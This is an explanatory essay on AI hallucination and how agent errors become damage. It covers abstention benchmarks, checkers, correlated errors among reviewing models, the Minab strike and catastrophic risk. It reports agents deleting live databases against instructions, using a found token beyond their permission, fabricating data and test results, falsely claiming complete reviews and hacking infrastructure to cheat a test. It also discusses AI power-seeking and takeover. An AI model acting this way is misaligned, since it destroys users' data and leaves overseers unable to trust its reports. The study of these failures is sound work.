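GPT-5-mini abstained on 51 percentage points more of the questions than o4-mini, and its error rate was 49 points lower. Its accuracy was only two points lower, so a comparison of accuracy alone would show a slight decline. By the AA-Omniscience formula, o4-mini's hallucination rate would be about 99% and GPT-5-mini's about 33%.

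The comparison also shows that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can have low hallucination rates. Early ones, including o4-mini, became known in 2025 for making more factual errors than the models before them, which could have suggested that reasoning itself makes models invent more. But GPT-5-mini, released about four months after o4-mini, is also a reasoning model, and Argon's 4% rate is at its highest reasoning setting.

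Longer reasoning may encourage some models to guess. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer finds a plausible candidate more often and then presents it as the answer, but two settings of one model are weak evidence for that.

Developers have had little reason to train models to abstain, since most tests reward guessing, but the Intelligence Index now gives them some. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to Carbon's 11%, it would gain 2.4 points on the index, minus a tenth of a point for each percentage point of accuracy it lost. That would close most of its gap with Fable 5.2, which leads it by about three points.

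### What search adds

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so a chatbot that can search the web will probably give false answers less often than these rates. With search, the model can read an answer instead of recalling it. A fact that appeared only once in the training data, and that the model never learned properly, may be easy to look up.

Search helps only if the model uses it, and a model that is confident in a false memory may answer without searching. The search also has to find a correct page, which it didn't in the case of the invented *Encanto* sequel. Kalai and colleagues expect accuracy to stay below 100% even with search and larger models, because some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, aren't on any page, and some questions are impossible to answer. Other questions are ambiguous, and the best response is to ask what the person meant.

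Even with the right documents, a model can write something that they don't support. Artificial Analysis tests models on legal work with Harvey LAB-AA, which has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also checks the work against the documents supplied with the task and gives no credit if it finds a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This rule is sensible because a complete, well-organised and persuasive contract summary can still include a clause that the contract lacks.

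Kalai and colleagues tried asking each of four models the same question twice and comparing its answers. This method needs no documents and catches guesses that vary between attempts, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### What an outside checker adds

A stronger remedy is a program that can test the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*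 (2026).

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps already proved. If Claude had proposed a plausible but invalid step on the way to this proof, Lean would have returned an error and Claude would have had to try something else. A high error rate therefore makes the search for a proof slower and more expensive, but it doesn't make the finished proof less reliable.

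Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. It can't check whether that statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People have to check that, but they only have to read the statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

Software tests are weaker checkers because they cover only the cases their writers thought of. They can also be wrong. Version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents, keeps all 66 tasks from version 4.0 but changes the programs that check the results. No program can check the answers to most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether a symptom is serious or what a stranger's birthday is.

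### How far more knowledge can go

For questions without a checker, the number of false answers depends on the gaps in a model's knowledge and on what it does when it reaches one. Training larger models on more text should shrink the gaps, because larger models can store more facts and more text repeats more of them. The top accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 57% on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, when GPT-5.5 led, to 67% by September 2026, on the same version of the test. It is unclear how much of this rise came from size and how much from better data or training methods.

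If models kept guessing as often as they do now, more knowledge would reduce false answers only slowly. At its current rate of about 57%, Fable 5.2 would have to raise its accuracy from 79% to about 92% to give as few false answers as Carbon does with an accuracy of 58%. If Fable 5.2 kept its present knowledge but guessed only as often as Carbon, its false answers would fall from about 12% of all questions to about 2%. It would also lose some correct answers, since some guesses are right. Results from the two small OpenAI models suggest this loss can be modest.

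Making models larger helps least with facts that follow no pattern, such as a birthday that was never published, which a search won't find either. On such questions, the error rate depends almost entirely on whether the developer has trained the model to say that it doesn't know.

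## How does a false belief in an AI agent turn into damage?

When an agent makes a false assumption, its later steps usually rely on it, as happened with Gemini CLI and the missing folder. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less harmful case. A user reported errors about missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create the tables and told the user that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after that, and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

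The agent had changed the code, but it had a false belief about what the change did. "Belief" here means an assumption that shows in what an agent writes and does, whether or not the model has a mind. Because of that belief, the user had to restart and lost some patience.

The same sequence causes damage when the action is more dangerous. Suppose an agent is connected to a company's live server but takes it for a test server, and deletes a database to tidy up. The server correctly returns a success message, which the agent interprets as a successful clean-up of test data, and it reports that the job is done. Because every command worked, the agent receives no error that would prompt it to check again.

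### Four kinds of failure

Some harmful actions don't start with a false belief. The table separates four failures, using the example of an agent whose job is to delete old log files from a test server that is low on disk space.

| Failure | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the environment | The agent takes the live server for the test server and deletes files there | Yes |
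| False report of its own actions | The agent says that it deleted the files but never ran the command | Yes |
| Misjudgement of what it may do | The agent also deletes a colleague's project, because that frees more space | No |
| Wrong goal | The agent aims for a lower disk-usage figure and alters the program that measures it | No |

An agent can overstep rules that it has just quoted correctly, so misjudging what it is allowed to do does not always mean holding a false belief about the rules. An agent with a wrong goal may also have an accurate picture of everything around it, and better information might even help it pursue that goal.

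In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) mention an extreme example involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that should have run in isolation worked together to hack Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to cheat on a test. The hack would have required many true beliefs about that infrastructure.

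OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was about 50%. A developer can apparently make a model much better at staying within its authorisation even though the model still often guesses.

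### Three deleted databases

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Fortune reported that the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent acted without permission, but it is less clear whether a false belief led it to do so. It wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. It may have concluded that the database itself was empty, but that is speculation based on the agent's own account.

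The hallucinations that people could check came later. One was the false statement that restoring the data would not work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* also lists fake data and fabricated test results, which would be a false report of the agent's own actions. Press reports listed there mention 4,000 invented users. Programmers often fill test databases with made-up people, so these users are a hallucination only if the agent presented them as real. The false statement about recovery did the most practical harm because it delayed the recovery. Records of the incident also need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor whose AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* lists permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

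A false belief is much easier to trace in the loss of the DataTalks.Club database on 26 February 2026. DataTalks.Club runs online courses, and its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss in detail that March in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of what already existed and began to build a second copy of everything.

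Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them most cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the platform, 2.5 years of coursework and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

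Fortune (2026) identified a setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swapped state file and the agent's belief that the list still covered only duplicates. The agent had swapped the file itself, so its own record of actions contained the evidence against this belief. It had the right goal and didn't defy an order, since Grigorev saw the proposal and didn't stop it. Claude had also advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev, who wrote that the incident was his fault, overruled this advice to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

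PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder describes the loss in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a copy of a system used to try out changes) when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, a kind of password, that would give it access, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

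The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Crane says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions without a request, so there is good evidence of a permission failure. The evidence for a false belief is weaker. The agent may have assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but the only source for this is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked for one.

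Crane calls that reply a confession, but a model generated it after the event, as with the apologies from the Gemini and Replit agents. The model could use the record of its actions to list correctly what it had done and which rules it had broken. Its account of what it had "guessed" beforehand is less reliable, because an explanation can be plausible without being true. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* recommended "a grain of salt" for the details that came from the chatbot. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's claim of "panic".

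### How often agents misreport their work

Three accidents can't show how common such failures are, but there are now measurements for false reports. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether payment software was ready for release, and asked the agents to say how they had scoped each review. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once, and no tools were deliberately broken, so a complete review was always possible. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

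By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Kept silent about a gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
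| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Of these five, Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims but misled its user most often, because it usually said nothing about the files it had missed. Measuring hallucination alone would make it look like the best of the group. The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

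Smyth and colleagues distinguish such overclaiming from hallucination, which they say researchers judge against the input or knowledge of the world. But the record of an agent's actions is part of its input. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, that record can serve as the reference world, and a claim to have read an unopened file is then a hallucination. This hallucination is odd because the model already had the information it needed. The record shows which files the agent has opened, so it can check without a search engine or vision.

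Yang and colleagues took a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. A repair can be sound even if the agent claims more for it than it has tested, so the 37% doesn't measure how much of the work was bad.

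In a sample of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, about 69% overstated success. The rest misreported what the agent had seen, cited evidence that didn't apply, or gave faulty technical explanations. Sorting out a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably under-represents subtle ones.

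False reports can also cause new false beliefs. When a project spans several sessions, the agent in each new session relies on notes from the last one. If the previous agent wrongly noted that the tables exist, the new agent starts from that assumption. False claims can also spread when agents delegate work to other agents. Anthropic acknowledges, in a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 can pass on such claims "without verifying them".

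### The arithmetic of long tasks

Such cases suggest a general argument against giving agents long tasks. If every step carries a small risk of error, a long enough task seems bound to fail. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Catching most errors before they do harm greatly reduces the risk, even if the agent makes as many errors as before. Catching 95% of them lowers the chance of a harmful error to 0.05% per step, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps to 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

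Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but one false belief can cause errors at many steps. Suppose the average is still one error per 100 steps, but errors come in runs of ten, each caused by a single false belief. A new run then starts at only 0.1% of steps, and the chance of at least one run in 100 steps is about 10% instead of 63%. Failures are less frequent, but each one involves ten errors. Checks aren't independent either. An agent that mistakes the live server for a test server will probably make the same mistake when it reviews its own work, so a 95% catch rate for typing errors may be a poor guide to how often it catches errors of this kind.

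Steps also differ in how much damage an error can do. PocketOS lost its database through one request. An agent that reads the wrong file can then read the right one, but it can't undo a deletion without a backup. If only two of the 100 steps are irreversible, a 1% error rate gives about a 2% chance of an error on at least one of them.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* notes that most research has looked at errors within a single cycle of an agent's work, and it treats their accumulation over many cycles as an open problem. *AgentHallu* (2026) approaches this problem by collecting records from seven agent systems and testing whether a model can find the step where a hallucination began.

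### What the time horizons show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which is usually much longer than the agent takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

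In March 2025, the argument that errors compound over many steps looked strong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, and the best time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

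At an uncorrected error rate of 1% per step, an agent would fail half the time after 69 steps. Agents take fewer actions than people do, but 69 is very few for 27 hours of skilled work. If such a task takes 1,000 steps, an agent that succeeds half the time can make fatal errors at no more than about 0.07% of steps. An agent with a 1% error rate could stay within that limit by catching 95% of its errors. Models now either make very few errors or find and repair most of them, so the claim that errors must compound until long tasks fail is wrong for tasks of this length.

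Failures also cluster by task more than accumulating bad luck would predict. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the model succeeded on every run for about a third of them and failed on every run for another third. Many of the failures must have come from something in the particular task that the model couldn't do.

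In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, a model that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only about 46% of 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty does rise with length, so models fail longer tasks more often.

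The 27-hour figure is uncertain, and checks on METR's earlier results show roughly how much such numbers depend on the method. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the growth rate hardly changed. Even a 12-hour horizon would be far longer than a 1% uncorrected error rate allows.

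### What a 50% success rate leaves open

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its 27-hour tasks, but the horizon doesn't measure how it fails. An agent that stops and says it is stuck counts as a failure, just like one that destroys its test environment and reports success. The difference between these failures matters more than the success rate to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database.

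Such a person would also want a success rate well above 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the risk of failure built up evenly with time, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. The evidence above contradicts that assumption, so the true figure could be quite different.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

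The largest reported gap between tests and real work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam estimated that the leading models in September 2026 could do 26.7-hour benchmark tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of capability instead of measuring it, and because some tasks that employees give to an agent may be impossible. Even if Naam's estimate were several times too high, a large gap would remain.

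### Checks that don't share the false belief

After the three accidents, people mostly changed the systems around the agents. Replit separated its customers' development databases from their live ones, so that a mistake in a development database can't reach a live one. Railway added a delay before deletions. Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, set up a nightly test that restores the database from a backup, and now runs every destructive command by hand. These changes raise the share of errors that do no lasting harm, but they don't make a model's beliefs more accurate.

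A second model can help catch false reports, because the record of the agent's work already contains the evidence against them. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with that record. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector could have caught the claim that the missing tables would now exist. But it checks the report only after the work is done, which would have been too late for PocketOS.

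## Could such errors cause a catastrophe?

The agent that wiped the PocketOS database had a token that allowed deletions, the hosting provider carried out its request at once, and the backups sat on the same volume. An AI system's error could do mass harm under similar conditions on a larger scale:

- The system controls something that can kill many people or cripple a society, or it advises the people who do.
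- The harm happens too quickly for anyone to intervene, or nobody can reverse it.
- The checks that should catch the error miss it.
- Many systems make the same error at about the same time.

The last condition isn't always necessary, because one error about a nuclear attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe. It matters most where a single error harms only a few people, as in medicine. It also makes checks by AI models less likely to work.

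### When the checkers share a blind spot

Suppose five reviewers examine an agent's plans, and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the reviewers are five copies of one model and miss nearly the same errors, almost 1 in 10 errors gets through.

Even a small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit. Suppose all five reviewers miss the same 1% of errors, and each independently misses about 9.1% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but about 1 error in 100 gets past all of them, which is 1,000 times as many as with independent reviewers. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly change this.

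For two reviewers there is an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study models that judge the same claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

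If each accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors always coincide.

Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, that difference would lower the share both miss only from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the experiment, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

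Larger groups of models also make errors on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. People were divided on many of the items, so the models may share fewer errors on clear-cut questions.

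Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Errors matched more often between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

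Mistakes in the answer keys probably inflate some of these figures, since good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's earlier report that its R1 model alone solved 97.3% of the full test, so strict marking or a faulty key may explain some of the 17 failures.

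Chen proves, without relying on that number, that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. In the example of five reviewers with a 1% blind spot, the correlation between any two is only about 0.09, so someone who measured only pairs might conclude that the reviewers were almost independent.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the correct answer. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the opposite claim must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and this test can't detect the error.

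A checker that uses different evidence from the agent it checks is more useful than one built by a different company. If an agent mistakes a live server for a test server, a second model that reads only the agent's notes will probably repeat the mistake. Even a very simple program could catch the error by checking the server's identity directly.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, according to AP's (2026) reconstruction. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all.

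The building had once belonged to a military base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The US Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless passed the building to the regional command with a label marking it as a military target. A preliminary military inquiry reportedly attributed the strike to this outdated label, according to Just Security, a legal publication.

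According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American news reports, an analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The summary also reports that some of the command's staff expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but this check failed. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

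Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and suggests ways to attack a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The total reached 13,000 within a month. If just one in 1,000 of those targets had a badly outdated label, 13 of them would have been the wrong sites.

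It isn't clear what part AI played in choosing the school. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is stronger than the article's summary, which lists reliance on Maven as a contributing cause alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who hold people responsible. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed.

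Accounts of the language model's role in Maven also differ. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude was part of the platform and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting targets. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, but noted that an unpublished Pentagon inquiry had not resolved what role AI played.

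No public evidence shows that a model invented anything about the school. If Maven recommended the school because of the label, the case resembles Google's summary of the nonexistent *Encanto* sequel, which was faithful to its source but false. A model that never hallucinated in the stricter sense could have made the same recommendation.

The Minab strike still shows how a false belief can pass through several checks. Semafor noted that human reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. The reviewers and the software made the same error because they relied on the same source. The strike caused an atrocious loss of life, but "catastrophe" in discussions of AI risk refers to far more deaths.

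### Nuclear warning, infrastructure and medicine

A single false belief could cause mass death most directly through nuclear weapons. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the display against reports from missile-warning satellites and radars, found no attack, and ended the alert within minutes.

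The satellites and radars were useful because a mistake in NORAD's computers couldn't affect them. If a language model summarised all the sensor reports for a president who had ten minutes to decide, an error by the model could misrepresent every sensor at once. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human could still base that decision on a false summary. The example is hypothetical, and a well-designed system would also show the president's advisers the original reports.

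In infrastructure, a single mistake can spread widely because many computers run the same software. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. No language model was involved, but an agent with permission to update that many machines could make a similar mistake. Technicians could restart the computers, so most services recovered within days. A catastrophe would probably require physical damage, for example to large power transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

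Medical errors usually harm one patient at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A doctor or pharmacist may catch such an answer, and different errors would affect different patients. A false belief shared by many doctors can do far more harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, believing it was safe, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects.

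A widely used model could spread a belief of this kind quickly. If a model advised on 100 million prescriptions and recommended a fatal drug combination in one of every 10,000, it could kill 10,000 people, assuming nobody intervened. Hospitals would probably notice deaths that followed soon after a prescription. An effect that took years to appear would be more dangerous. Doctors may also become worse at catching errors as they rely on AI. The same report cites a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months detected about 6% fewer tumours when they worked without it.

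### Accidents without a villain

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how small faults can lead to disasters in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that operators can't easily foresee. Tight coupling means that one event quickly triggers the next and there is little slack for recovery. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely stops the others. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

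A false belief was central to Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They then reduced the emergency flow of water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Gemini CLI made a similar mistake when it proceeded as if its command to create a folder had worked.

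Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that constant training, backup systems and a willingness to report mistakes could keep even complex operations very safe. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, including some that safety devices had helped to cause, and judged that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. But none of them led to a nuclear war, so the safeguards evidently did some good as well.

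In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside apply this research to the organisations that build and use AI. They warn that accidents can happen even without bad intentions or competitive pressure. In one example, a programming change at OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward during training, and a model learned overnight to write sexually explicit text. They recommend several layers of defence, so that an error has to get through a hole in every layer to cause harm. As with the five reviewers, this works well only if the holes are in different places.

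The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself, and that agents built on the same model may fail together. It acknowledges that there is little evidence of such joint failures among agents in use. The theory explains why a catastrophe could happen, but gives no good estimate of how likely one is.

### Does error limit danger?

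Many researchers worry more about an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal than about one that hallucinates. Such a system might seize power because power would help it achieve almost any goal. To succeed, it would have to plan over a long period, hide its actions and overcome people who tried to stop it. Every false belief would increase the chance of failure or discovery. On this view, frequent hallucination would make a system too incompetent to be very dangerous, and a system that rarely hallucinates would be dangerous mainly if its goals were wrong.

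An assessment from early 2026 supported part of this argument but is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long cyberattacks alone, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* reported. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and the best models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

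These gains did not require models to stop hallucinating. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models, yet when it lacks a fact, it still gives a false answer more often than it declines to answer. An agent attacking a program gets immediate feedback and can try again after a wrong guess, while an agent recalling a medical fact often gets none. A model can therefore be very capable at one task and unreliable at another, and people may trust it with the second because it did so well at the first.

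People can also hand power to a system they know is inaccurate. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). These figures measure image recognition, not a language model, and Maven may have improved since then. But the Pentagon valued its speed enough to use it throughout the war. In March, weeks after the Minab strike, the Pentagon also made Maven a long-term official programme, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

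Errors make it harder for an AI to win power against resistance, but they limit an AI much less if people have already given it power because they found it useful. In the worst case, an AI that competently pursues a wrong goal could still be more dangerous than a mistaken one, because it could adapt when people tried to stop it, whereas a mistaken system has no reason to resist correction. But a fatal mistake requires far less capability than a takeover, so it could happen sooner.

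### Systematic and incoherent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which type of failure becomes more common as models improve. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. They compare high-bias failures to pursuing a wrong goal and high-variance failures to industrial accidents.

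The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks that required more reasoning or more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so they compared different attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were again more incoherent than shorter ones, although both succeeded about equally often.

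Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

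Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may "sometimes cause industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support the claim about accidents better than the claim about goals, because bias and variance don't correspond neatly to wrong goals and accidents. For example, if a model has learned a false date of birth and repeats it every time, its error is entirely bias, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

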